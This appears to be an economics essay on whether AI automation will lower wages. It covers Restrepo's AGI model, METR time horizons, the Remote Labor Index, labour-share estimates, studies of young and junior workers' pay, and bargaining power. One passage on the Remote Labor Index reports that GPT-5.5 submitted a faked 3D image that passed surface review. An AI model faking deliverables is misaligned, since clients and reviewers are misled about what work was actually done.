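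Fradkin has a more basic doubt about whether people would be useful at all in fully automated production. He asks what a person could contribute to an automated chip factory, where they would still need to be fed. Restrepo's equations treat every hour of human work as a saving of compute and omit the costs of accommodating people, such as lighting, safe temperatures and slower machines. For some work, those costs could exceed the saving. Companies now design some warehouses to run with very few people, which suggests that this sometimes happens.

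### Work that people want people to do

Some work may have value only because a person does it. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) give the example of sport in *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper. A machine could run faster than any sprinter, but spectators want to see human effort and achievement, so it is hard to say how much compute would replace an athlete.

In Hanson's model, if owners of capital always spend a fixed fraction of output on services that only people can provide, wages rise with output even after machines can do everything else. In his example, reserving 5 per cent of output for such services slows growth only moderately, with the economy doubling every 27 months instead of every 18.

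The same assumption greatly changes wages in the two-task economy. With 9,900 units of compute and both tasks automated, compute alone produces 4,950. If its owners spent 5 per cent of that on services from the hundred workers, each worker would earn about 2.5 instead of 0.50, and wages would rise as compute grew.

The outcome then depends on whether the fraction stays fixed as people get richer. Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that rising incomes shift spending towards health care, entertainment and education, which now employ many people. But patients pay doctors mainly to get well. Restrepo asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacks "the human touch". He thinks enough extra compute can make up for whatever a machine lacks, so a preference for people only makes some work more expensive to automate.

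He accepts in his slides that the value of art and sport comes from watching people, but he expects both to compete with entertainment made by AI. He also argues that such tastes are cultural, and says the American football star Tom Brady would have been poor in Colombia. Even if the whole world valued some art form without limit, he argues, it would support rising pay for only a few performers. This last point seems stronger for sport, where millions can watch one match, than for nursing or teaching small children, where each worker can look after only a few people.

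Benzell gives the example of a Jewish tradition in which the parents of some first-born sons pay five silver coins to a kohen, a member of the priestly family. Custom could keep AI out of that role indefinitely. But the payment is fixed, so it would shrink as a share of a growing economy unless silver became more valuable. To keep labour's share up, people would have to spend more on each other as they got richer.

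Thompson and colleagues concede that none of this has to stop growth. They propose a weaker definition of AGI, in which machines can do enough kinds of work for output to grow without limit, even if some work stays human. Most of Restrepo's results would probably still hold under that definition, but his conclusion that all pay stops growing would not hold if spending on the remaining human work grew with people's incomes.

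People may also want to work even if no one needs the work done. Thompson and colleagues suggest that as basic needs are met, people turn to work that lets them create and learn, which full automation would take away. Restrepo thinks jobs have also given people the sense that others would miss them if they stopped. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that after AGI "we would not be missed".

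### Other scarce inputs

The economy in Restrepo's model contains only compute and people, and doubling both doubles output. Thompson and colleagues doubt this, because materials such as rare earths could limit growth however much compute there is. Leaving out other inputs is also the main reason wages level off in Restrepo's model but collapse in Hanson's. In Hanson's model, machine workers become cheaper much faster than the factories and buildings they work with, so the number of machines per building keeps rising and each machine adds less. Human workers compete with these machines, so their wages fall too. Trammell and Korinek find that full automation lowers labour's share of income, but that wages could rise or fall depending on natural resources, returns to scale and the direction of new technology.

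Thompson and colleagues also question the premise of limitless compute. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48 per cent a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8 per cent a year between 2008 and 2013. Better software can make up for slower hardware progress for a time, but algorithms have theoretical limits too. If the cost of AI falls slowly, people could remain the cheaper option for many tasks long after machines can do them, and Restrepo's long run might be very far away.

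One of their examples shows how quickly such arguments can become outdated. In October 2025 they cited ARC-AGI-2, a test of applying unfamiliar rules, on which the best AI scored 16 per cent and people averaged 62. They thought AI might need many orders of magnitude more compute to overtake people on such tasks. Thirteen months later OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test.

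They are also less sure than Restrepo that workers gain. He compares an economy with no automation to one with AGI, but today's economy is already partly automated. In the table, the wage under full automation is the same as with no machines, but less than half the wage under partial automation.

### How much work can AI do now?

Nobody can test Restrepo's first premise directly, because it covers all work at some unknown date. But recent tests show how fast AI is becoming able to do certain kinds of work.

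METR measures AI models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software. It also reports that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, in the autumn of 2028.

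The doubling time in this trend is better established than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

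AI does worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the models are improving. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that METR rated the best recent design "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

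Faisal also describes an analysis of company data by the writer and investor Ramez Naam. If a model has to succeed 80 per cent of the time on the tasks employees actually give it, the horizon is about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart are more than thirty times as long. Some of that gap may come from vague instructions or missing background information, which a new employee would also struggle with.

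The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary paid work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 projects that freelancers had completed through the website Upwork, in 23 fields including architecture, animation and data analysis. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that the median project took a professional 11.5 hours, and that human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The best AI completed 2.5 per cent of projects to that standard in October 2025 and 16.1 per cent in July 2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

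That very fast rise makes the first premise much more believable for work that people can do online from start to finish. The same model did less well on work inside an organisation. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A freelance project comes with a written brief and ends with a file, while much of an employee's work depends on knowing things that nobody has written down.

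Neither METR's tasks nor the index covers physical work. Anthropic mentions substantial progress on robotics evaluations, but that is still far from being able to rewire an old house or run a kindergarten class. For such work, the first premise is still mostly an assumption.

The headline scores also leave out cost, and in Restrepo's model pay depends on cost. The freelance projects were worth about $600 each on average. In the July round, Claude Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each attempt. If it had always spent the full amount, each acceptable result would have cost about $930, more than hiring the freelancer. At a success rate of 41.3 per cent and the same spending, the cost would be about $360. The comparison is rough, because many attempts may have cost less than the limit and the projects that AI completes may be the cheaper ones. But it shows that a higher success rate can change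 an employer's choice even if the price of computing stays the same.

The $360 also excludes the cost of checking which results are acceptable. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked image that a reviewer could detect only by opening the model and inspecting its geometry. In the index's own trial of AI review, the AI reviewer overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. So for now a buyer also has to pay a person to check the work.

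Some buyers also want a person to be responsible for the result. A client who orders a structural drawing, for example, wants an engineer who will answer for it if the building cracks. Restrepo's model can account for this only if extra compute can substitute for this responsibility, as he thinks it can for a therapist's empathy. More compute could make errors rarer, but courts, insurers and legislators decide who pays for the remaining ones, and they could require a human signature long after machines draw better than engineers do.

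## When automation lowers pay

Economists who frame automation differently predict different effects on pay when machines take over a little more of the work but people still do some of it. Their predictions differ both for workers who lose tasks and for the average worker, who may gain from cheaper goods.

### What each framing predicts

| Framing | Pay of workers whose tasks machines can do | Average pay |
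|---|---|---|
| Contest | Falls | Falls |
| Better capital | Rises | Rises |
| Tasks | Falls relative to other workers' pay, and sometimes outright | Rises if the machines save enough money |
| Weak links | Rises for people who keep a scarce task | Rises until machines can do the scarce tasks too |

A fall in exposed workers' pay fits both the contest and the task framings, so economists need to know what happened to other workers to tell the two apart. Other workers gain nothing in a contest, but in the task model they gain because production has become cheaper, and their gains may outweigh the exposed workers' losses. The labour share helps to distinguish the task model from the view of automation as better capital. Automation always lowers the labour share in the task model, whereas better capital lowers it only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is above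 1.

Economists can easily observe relative pay, but the effect of automation on average pay is much harder to find because they can't observe how the American economy would have developed without the machines.

Pay also depends on which part of a job machines take over. Over the past 40 years the number of accounting clerks fell by 32 per cent and their pay rose by 39 per cent, while the number of stock clerks rose by 175 per cent and their pay fell by 13 per cent, according to figures from Autor and Thompson reported in ifeng Tech's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026). Computers probably took routine work from accounting clerks and expert work from stock clerks. Overall demand still rose more for stock clerks, whose total earnings (number of workers multiplied by pay) more than doubled, while those of accounting clerks fell by about 5 per cent.

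### How much capital each worker has

In the small economy of 100 tasks, the wage fell by 15 per cent when machines went from doing 40 tasks to doing 50. That economy had one unit of capital per worker, where a unit is enough machinery to do one worker's job. If k is the number of units per worker and β is the share of tasks that machines do, then

wage = [k(1 − β)/β]^β

Moving β from 0.4 to 0.5 has very different effects depending on k:

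| Capital per worker (k) | Wage, machines do 40 tasks | Wage, machines do 50 tasks | Change in wage | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.00 | −15% | +2% |
| 4 | 2.05 | 2.00 | −2% | +17% |
| 9 | 2.83 | 3.00 | +6% | +27% |

The labour share drops from 60 to 50 per cent in every row, so output has to rise by a fifth for the wage to stay the same. Output rises by that much when k is about 5.

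The amount of capital per worker determines how much money a machine saves. With one unit per worker, capital is expensive, and a machine does the first of the ten tasks for 33 per cent less than a person would. With nine units, it does the task for 93 per cent less. The displacement is the same in both cases, but the productivity effect is far larger with nine units.

An economy can also move down the table over time. When k is 1, the automation raises what a unit of capital earns from 0.78 to 1.00, which gives owners a reason to buy more. Once they have added 38 per cent to the stock, the wage is back at 1.18. If they keep buying until capital earns 0.78 again, they will have added 63 per cent in total, and the wage will be 1.28, which is 8 per cent higher than before the automation.

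If capital grows by 3 per cent a year and the workforce stays the same, the wage takes eleven years to recover. Ricardo expected new savings to make up for workers' losses "soon", which in this example means about a quarter of a working life. Another round of automation in the meantime would delay the recovery. So economists who disagree about whether automation will lower or raise pay may be using the same model but considering different decades.

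### Can the labour share be too high?

Autor and Kausik (2026) generalise this reasoning in *Resolving the automation paradox*. Automation lowers the labour share but may raise output per worker, so the average wage is highest at some particular labour share. They prove that, with competitive markets and constant returns to scale, this share depends only on capital per worker.

In the small economy, the labour share that maximises wages is 78 per cent when capital per worker (k) is 1, 58 per cent when k is 4 and 48 per cent when k is 9. If k is 9 and the labour share is 60 per cent, further automation would therefore raise wages. If k is 4 and the labour share is the same, wages would peak after about two more tasks were automated, and automating ten would go past that peak.

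Autor and Kausik then ask which side of the peak real countries are on. They fit a production function to data for the United States from 1954 to 2019 and for Japan and ten European countries from 1995 to 2020 or 2021. They conclude that the labour share was too high in all twelve. For the United States, they estimate that a 1 per cent fall in the labour share raises the average wage by 2.4 per cent. The American share fell by about 0.1 per cent a year, which by this estimate accounted for 16 per cent of real wage growth over the period. The share rose slightly in the other countries, which Autor and Kausik estimate reduced wage growth by about 6 per cent.

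If this is right, public worry about the falling labour share has the matter backwards, at least for average pay. The theorem holds, but the estimates are much less secure. When σ is 1, the formula behind them reduces to

percentage wage gain from a 1 per cent fall in the labour share = labour share × ln k − 1

where ln is the natural logarithm. Autor and Kausik measure k in dollars of capital per hour of labour. Their American result implies that it averaged roughly $180. With a labour share of 62 per cent, the formula then gives a wage gain of 2.2 per cent, close to their own figure, which uses a σ of 0.92. But suppose someone counts the same capital in thousands of dollars. Then k is 0.18, and the formula gives a loss of 2.1 per cent. The effect of automation on pay cannot depend on whether a statistician counts in dollars or in thousands of dollars. Autor and Kausik convert yen, pounds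 and kronor into euros to make countries comparable, but this only gives all of those countries the same arbitrary unit.

The problem doesn't arise in the small economy because its unit of capital is the amount that replaces one worker. Counting capital in dollars and labour in hours amounts to assuming that one dollar's worth of machinery can do an hour of work every year, which would make almost any automation a bargain.

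A more realistic unit changes the answer. North American warehouses pay about $67,000 for a robot. If one robot replaced one person working 2,000 hours a year, each of those hours would take about $33 of machinery to replace. The $180 would then be worth 5.4 hours of labour, and the formula would give a wage gain of almost zero. This estimate is crude because much of a country's capital is buildings and robots often work more than one shift, but it suggests that the United States could be on either side of the peak.

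Autor and Kausik's explanation of wage growth may also count the same gain twice. They add the effect of the falling labour share to the effects of extra capital and total factor productivity, but productivity figures already include any extra output that automation produces from the same capital and labour. The three effects add up to within about 1 per cent of actual American wage growth, though they fitted the formula to the same data.

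They acknowledge their other main assumption, that technology or investment caused the labour share to fall. If employers have instead gained power over workers, a lower share means lower pay with no extra output to offset it. They also warn that average pay can rise while pay falls in some industries, and that a lower labour share increases inequality because few people own much capital.

### Five hundred groups of American workers

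Acemoglu and colleagues divided the American workforce into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and whether people were born in the country, and followed the groups from 1980 to 2016. When a group lost 10 per cent of its tasks to automation, its pay fell by 12 per cent relative to other groups, and its hours of work per person fell by 8.2 per cent. When a group gained 10 per cent more new tasks, its relative pay rose by 8.5 per cent and its hours by 26 per cent.

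These effects are large and match what the task model predicts. Industry-wide productivity growth and changes in firms' profit margins explained much less. But we can't tell from these effects whether automation lowered anyone's pay in absolute terms.

Suppose office clerks lose a tenth of their tasks to machines and gardeners lose none. In one country the machines are so good that gardeners' pay rises by 15 per cent and clerks' pay rises by 1 per cent. In another the machines are mediocre, so gardeners' pay rises by only 2 per cent and clerks' pay falls by 10 per cent. Clerks fall 12 per cent behind gardeners in both countries. A statistical comparison of the two groups gives the same result in each country because it removes any gain the groups share. The dispute about average pay is over the size of that shared gain, which is called the productivity effect.

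The comparison can also understate the harm. If displaced clerks take up gardening, gardeners' pay falls too. The pay gap between the two groups then shrinks, even though the clerks are no better off.

Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge both problems. To estimate absolute effects from relative ones, they combine their measures of automation and new tasks with estimates of how losses spread between groups and with elasticities from other research. This is reasonable, but it means the estimated effect on the average worker depends on the model as well as the data.

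The falling real wages of less-educated American men are more direct evidence. So for at least some of the people who lost tasks, the productivity effect was too small to offset displacement and whatever else was lowering their pay.

### Robots in regions and in firms

Acemoglu and Restrepo compared American local labour markets by how heavily their industries had adopted industrial robots. In the version they published in 2020, one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 0.42 per cent and the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points. The losses fell mainly on manual workers.

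Studies of individual firms often appear to contradict this. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Claire Lelarge found that French manufacturing firms that bought robots went on to employ more people.

Both results can be true. Suppose an industry has 1,000 workers, 200 of them at a firm that buys robots. The firm can now undercut its competitors, so it wins some of their customers and grows to 220 workers, while the competitors shrink from 800 to 760. A study comparing the firms will find that employment grew 15 percentage points faster at the firm with robots, even though the industry lost 20 jobs. In France, the robot buyers did expand at their competitors' expense, and overall employment tended to be lower where more firms adopted robots.

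A regional study includes nearby competitors and the shops where laid-off workers used to spend their money, but it leaves out benefits that arise elsewhere. If robots in Michigan make cars cheaper for people in Colorado, a comparison of the two states will not count that as a gain from robots. Regional studies therefore tend to make automation look worse for the country than it is, while firm studies tend to make it look better. Acemoglu and Restrepo's figure of 0.42 per cent includes an allowance for trade between regions, which again comes from a model.

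### Young workers in exposed jobs

Forecasts of how tools like ChatGPT, released in November 2022, will affect work still vary widely. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) contrast two of them in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. Amodei warns that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years, while Acemoglu predicts that it will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade.

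The most closely watched American evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with and divided them into fifths.

They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment grew by about 6 per cent overall after November 2022 and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. The shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers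 show no comparable gap.

The gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. Young people became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. Base pay did not fall either. The losers are people who would otherwise have got a first job, and figures on employees' pay do not include them.

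How people use AI also matters. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where Claude's users mostly delegate tasks to it, but was flat or rising where they mostly work through tasks with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think AI may replace textbook knowledge, which is most of what a beginner has, while making experience more valuable. This fits the task model, in which the same technology can displace one group and raise demand for another.

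Other things happened after 2022, though. Interest rates rose sharply, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work changed who competes for office jobs. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes evidence that job advertisements for exposed occupations began to fall before ChatGPT appeared, when interest rates were rising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations. The table gives the growth in young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed, at firms they could follow from 2018:

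| What the comparison allows for | Gap since November 2022 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept widening long after rates peaked. Education explains about half. After controlling for all the factors together, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the remaining gap could be zero.

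It is hard to judge how much this weakens the case against AI. Occupations exposed to AI tend to employ graduates. If graduates are struggling for some other reason, the comparison makes AI look responsible when it isn't. But if AI is the reason employers want fewer new graduates, controlling for education removes part of the effect researchers are trying to measure. A similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree supports the second explanation. Whatever the cause, unemployment among recent graduates rose by 1.6 percentage points in three years, to 5.6 per cent in early 2026, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

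The size of the gap is also uncertain. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic, although the difference had mostly reversed by November 2022. ADP's customer base overrepresents large firms and exposed jobs, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. In its summary of the August update, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) accepts that the data alone cannot establish how much of the divergence AI caused.

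### Danish workers who use chatbots

Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, but firms that employ people in that occupation may use it heavily or not at all. Humlum and Vestergaard measured use directly by surveying 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in eleven highly exposed occupations, such as software developer, accountant, journalist and office clerk. They linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's earnings and hours, and compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release.

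Two years after that release, they found no effect on earnings, hours or hourly pay, and their estimates ruled out average effects larger than 2 per cent in either direction. The same was true of daily chatbot users and of people who said they had become much more productive.

One reason is that the tools saved little time. In the 2025 version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard put the average saving at 3 per cent. If all of that had gone into pay, they would still have been able to detect the raise. Most users said they spent the saved time on other work tasks, so employers probably got much of the benefit.

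Chatbot users were more likely to change occupation, often moving into IT support or office work, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other employees'. Too few people moved to affect the average. People who are already doing well may be quicker to try new tools and to change jobs, so the chatbots may not have caused the faster growth.

Employment of young people in exposed occupations has fallen in Denmark, as in America, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged the use of AI than at those that didn't. The Danish results therefore challenge the American ones on whether chatbots are replacing beginners. If they were, one would expect the firms that use chatbots most to hire the fewest beginners.

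The robot studies suggest a possible answer. A translation agency that avoids AI can lose customers to one that uses it, and then both need fewer junior translators. Comparing the two agencies would not reveal this shared fall in demand. The actual comparison between workplaces was also less sharp than it sounds, because about 40 per cent of workers had used chatbots even at workplaces that did nothing to promote them.

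The bigger limitation is that the Danish records end in December 2024, when AI could reliably do only short pieces of work by itself. METR's estimate of AI's time horizon has since risen to as much as 27 hours. Humlum and Vestergaard's results are good evidence that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 had little effect on pay, but they are not evidence about the agents of 2026.

### Pay in exposed occupations since 2022

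*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) reached a gloomier conclusion about pay. The investment company Apollo published the white paper in July 2026, and the business press gave it much attention in September. The study used Anthropic's records of what people do with Claude to identify occupations in which people already use it for at least half of the tasks, weighted by importance. It compared these exposed occupations with others from 2015 to 2025. After 2023, real pay in the exposed occupations was 6.7 per cent lower than if it had kept up with pay in the others. This is the total shortfall, not an annual one.

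They found no effect on employment and suggest that firms are taking the gains from AI by holding down pay while keeping their staff. But their margin of error runs from a fall in employment of about a fifth to a rise of about a tenth, so there may be an effect they couldn't detect.

The study covers 321 of about 800 occupations, and only 11 of them count as highly exposed, according to ifeng Tech. Splitting so few occupations into smaller groups gives strange results. Edlich and Slok report a 24 per cent shortfall in service jobs, a category that includes waiters, childcare workers and police officers, but they advise caution about the figure, which can rest on only a handful of exposed occupations. AI may also not be the cause. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found a similar squeeze on pay in exposed British occupations, but it began around 2019.

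Edlich and Slok also estimate that exposed workers lose $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each. They treat a relative gap as an absolute loss, but the example of the clerks and gardeners shows that one does not imply the other. Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, makes the same objection using the example of software. If AI makes programs cheaper to write, companies may spend the savings on other kinds of staff. Part of the gap between programmers and other workers would then come from the other workers' raises.

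Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) reach a similar result in a more careful study, *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*. They compared 431 American occupations within the same industries, such as finance, information and professional services, to exclude anything that affected a whole industry, including the slump in technology hiring. They also allowed for remote work. Pay in occupations near the top of the exposure range fell by 4.9 per cent by 2025 relative to occupations near the bottom, with no detectable change in employment. The gap had been 6.7 per cent in 2024.

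They found bigger effects on the pay of new staff. In data from online profiles and job advertisements running to June 2026, the same difference in exposure was associated with 8.7 per cent lower advertised pay and 10.8 per cent lower starting pay, though the starting-pay figures are partly estimates. The loss was about 7.5 per cent in junior positions and 3.2 per cent in the middle ranks, with no clear effect for senior staff. Junior staff over 40 were affected as well as younger ones, so age does not fully explain the losses.

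Findings from the Dallas Fed, one of the Federal Reserve's regional banks, seem incompatible with this. The bank found no relationship between exposure to AI and wage growth across 205 occupations since the autumn of 2022. Average weekly pay rose by 16.7 per cent in computer systems design, compared with 7.5 per cent nationally, before adjusting for inflation.

Average pay is a poor guide, however, when firms stop hiring beginners. An office might have five juniors who earn $30 an hour and five seniors who earn $50, an average of $40. If two juniors leave without being replaced and the firm refills the other three junior posts at $27, the average rises to about $41.40. A study of average pay would record a raise of more than 3 per cent, even though every junior post now pays less or has disappeared. Azar and colleagues checked for changes in workers' education and experience and still found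 lower pay.

The payroll study also seems to contradict the work of Azar and colleagues, because it finds fewer jobs but no fall in pay, while they find lower pay but no fall in jobs. Much of the difference may come from which workers they measure. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, so a 19 per cent shortfall among them is less than 2 per cent of all employment, which a study of all ages could easily miss. Employers also seldom cut the base pay of existing employees, but they can offer new recruits less.

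So pay for new and junior staff has probably weakened in American occupations exposed to AI, relative to other occupations, and AI is a plausible cause. Acemoglu is more sceptical. He told CNBC that nobody has yet produced convincing evidence that AI has significantly affected the wages of any industry or group, though he sees growing evidence that it is affecting entry-level jobs. In the United States, where workers change jobs easily and the safety net is thin, he expects any damage to eventually affect pay more than the number of jobs.

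None of these studies estimates how AI has affected the average wage. Azar and colleagues point out that ChatGPT became available to everyone at once and may indirectly affect even occupations with little exposure, so no group of workers can serve as an unaffected comparison group.

They did find one change that could hold down pay even where AI has replaced nobody. Workers in highly exposed occupations have become less likely to move straight to another job. The rate fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level, though these workers did not become more likely to end up out of work. Their decisions to leave also depend less than before on what their employer pays. An accountant who suspects that other firms have stopped hiring accountants is in a weaker position to bargain for higher pay, even if the suspicion is wrong.

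## Whether living standards can rise when wages do not

A household's living standard can rise while its wages fall, but only if it receives enough of the gains from machines as property income or government transfers. One could therefore argue that the important division is between people who own machines and people who don't, rather than between people and machines.

### One machine, two kinds of owner

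Suppose ten parcel sorters each earn $1,200 for a 40-hour week. A new machine costs $2,400 a week and lets five people do all the work. If an outside owner buys it, five sorters lose their jobs, the other five keep the same hours and pay, and the owner gains $3,600 a week. If the ten sorters own the business and buy the same machine, they can share the remaining work. Each then works 20 hours a week and takes home $960.

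In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Karl Marx wrote that workers began by attacking machines, and that only time and experience taught them to distinguish "between machinery and its employment by capital". He argued that machinery by itself shortens working hours, makes work lighter and enriches the people who produce, but that when capitalists use it, it lengthens hours, makes work more intense and keeps the producers poor. Some economists took this complaint for an attack on machinery itself. Marx compared them to Bill Sikes, the murderer in *Oliver Twist*, telling a jury that the knife was to blame and asking whether they wanted to live without knives.

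Owners could also use machines to win disputes. James Nasmyth, who invented the steam hammer, told an official commission that he brought in self-acting machine tools after long strikes by engineers in 1851. A boy could operate one of these tools. Nasmyth cut the number of grown men he employed from 1,500 to 750, and his profits rose considerably.

Marx still called the machine a competitor of the worker, though in his account it competes on behalf of its owner. He thought displaced workers would crowd into other trades and push pay down there.

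### Bargaining power

The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) emphasizes bargaining power rather than ownership. Bivens and Zipperer (2024), in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, start from the difficulty of changing jobs, which may mean a longer commute, different childcare and the loss of friends at work. If a worker adds $30 an hour and would accept $24 to avoid changing jobs, the job can continue at any wage in between. Unions, minimum wages and the level of unemployment help determine which wage the worker gets.

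Bivens and Zipperer argue that the timing of weak pay growth in the United States doesn't fit technology as the cause. Shifts between occupations fell from about 13 per cent of all jobs in the 1970s to 6 per cent in the 2000s, although one would expect them to rise if computers were displacing people faster. In the late 1990s the internet spread and productivity growth sped up, yet most workers got healthy raises, which Bivens and Zipperer attribute to low unemployment. After 2000 the employment rate of Americans with a high school education but no degree fell sharply, while other rich countries with access to the same technology had no such fall.

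Stansbury and Summers (2020), in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis*, support this view with data on individuals, industries and states. Where workers have lost power, wages are lower and profits take a larger share of income. In *Declining worker power versus rising monopoly power*, they attribute this loss of power mainly to weaker unions, a lower real minimum wage, pressure from shareholders and more ruthless management. They also think it explains why unemployment could fall further than before without setting off inflation, since workers with little power don't push for raises.

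The figures on occupations are good evidence against mass displacement. They are weaker evidence against a slow loss of tasks, because Autor, Levy and Murnane found that computers can change what people do in a job whose title stays the same.

Bivens and Zipperer's best example is the black box in long-distance lorries. Companies first installed it to check that drivers took their rest breaks, but many now use it to avoid paying drivers when the cargo isn't moving. The same box could prove that a driver had queued for nine hours at a port, and drivers with enough bargaining power could demand pay for those hours. Bivens and Zipperer suspect that the strong Teamsters union of the 1950s would have kept the box out of lorries.

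### Technology changes who has power

The lorry example also shows that a new device can weaken workers even if no law changes and no union closes, which this argument leaves out. Bivens and Zipperer explain that an employer can get people to work hard either by paying them well enough that they fear losing the job or by watching them closely. If watching becomes cheaper, more employers will choose it and pay will fall.

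Workers' bargaining power also encourages automation, because firms gain more from replacing workers who earn a rent, meaning pay above what they could get elsewhere. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) estimate that between 1980 and 2016 automation pushed Americans out of jobs that paid about 35 per cent more than they could have earned elsewhere. Within groups of similar workers, the biggest losses came between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay, as one would expect if firms had automated the jobs with the highest rents.

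By their estimate, automation explains 52 per cent of the growth in pay gaps between groups since 1980. Lost rents account for 10 of those 52 points, and the ordinary fall in demand for displaced workers for the other 42. Cheaper production raised total factor productivity by 3 per cent over the 36 years, but moving workers out of jobs that paid rents and into less valuable work cancelled between 60 and 90 per cent of that gain.

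These results suggest that technology widened pay gaps more than lost bargaining power did, but the comparison is not quite fair to EPI. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that each job's rent stays fixed, so workers can lose it only by losing the job. Their model leaves out unions that accept pay cuts because employers have threatened to buy robots, as well as the laws that weakened those unions.

Bivens and Zipperer accept that AI could prove them wrong, though they saw no sign of this in 2024. At an event in May 2026, EPI (2026) said that opinion on technology and inequality had been moving towards its view "until AI". A strike would not hurt an employer whose machines can do every task, because that employer does not need the strikers.

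### Could workers carry on without AI?

Restrepo's model of AGI has no unions and no employers with power over wages, yet he argues that total wages cannot fall below what they were before machines could do any work. A hundredth of the workforce, with the same mix of skills as the whole, could produce as people did before, in what he calls a no-AGI zone. With constant returns to scale, they would make a hundredth of the old output, all of which used to go to wages.

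The rest of the economy meanwhile loses the output those workers were adding, which in a competitive market equals their present pay. A competitive economy already organises production in the most productive way, so moving people into the zone can't raise total output. The zone therefore produces no more than the rest of the economy loses, which means present wages must be at least as high as the old ones. Particular groups can still lose, because the argument covers only the total.

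The argument holds only if production in the zone requires nothing but labour. Restrepo points out that it breaks down if production also requires another scarce input, because the zone then has to compete with the AGI economy for it. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, a forum post, makes a related point about constant returns. Doubling the number of workers and machines might not double output, because the amount of land would stay the same.

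Land can be added to the model in one line. Let

Y = T^0.3 × N^0.7

where Y is output, T is land and N is the number of workers plus the number of machines, each of which does exactly what a worker does. Start with 100 units of land, 100 workers and no machines. Output is 100. Workers receive 70 per cent of it, so the wage is 0.70, and landowners receive 30.

Now add 900 machines. Output rises to 501, but ten times as many workers and machines share the same land, so each adds less and the wage falls to 0.35. Rent rises from 30 to 150, and the owners of the machines receive 316. What happens to a worker's income depends on what the worker owns:

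| Property of each worker | Income before the machines | Income with 900 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| An equal share of the land | 1.00 | 1.85 |
| Equal shares of the land and the machines | 1.00 | 5.01 |

The wage halves in every row. A worker with no property is half as well off as before, and one with an equal share of everything is five times as well off. (The example ignores the cost of building and running the machines, so 5.01 is too generous.)

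The workers without property can't escape by going back to the old methods, when each worked one unit of land and produced one unit of output. A unit of land now rents for 1.50, so they would make a loss. At best, a worker can rent a tenth of a unit, produce 0.50, pay 0.15 in rent and keep 0.35, the same as the outside wage. Ricardo's farmer made a similar choice about how to use his land when he gave the food of fifty men to horses.

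Restrepo has two replies. The first is that AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy, for instance through better crops, taller buildings or cheaper solar power. This is true, but the supply has to expand a lot to restore the wage. In the example, the wage returns to 0.70 only when usable land has grown tenfold, as much as the combined number of workers and machines.

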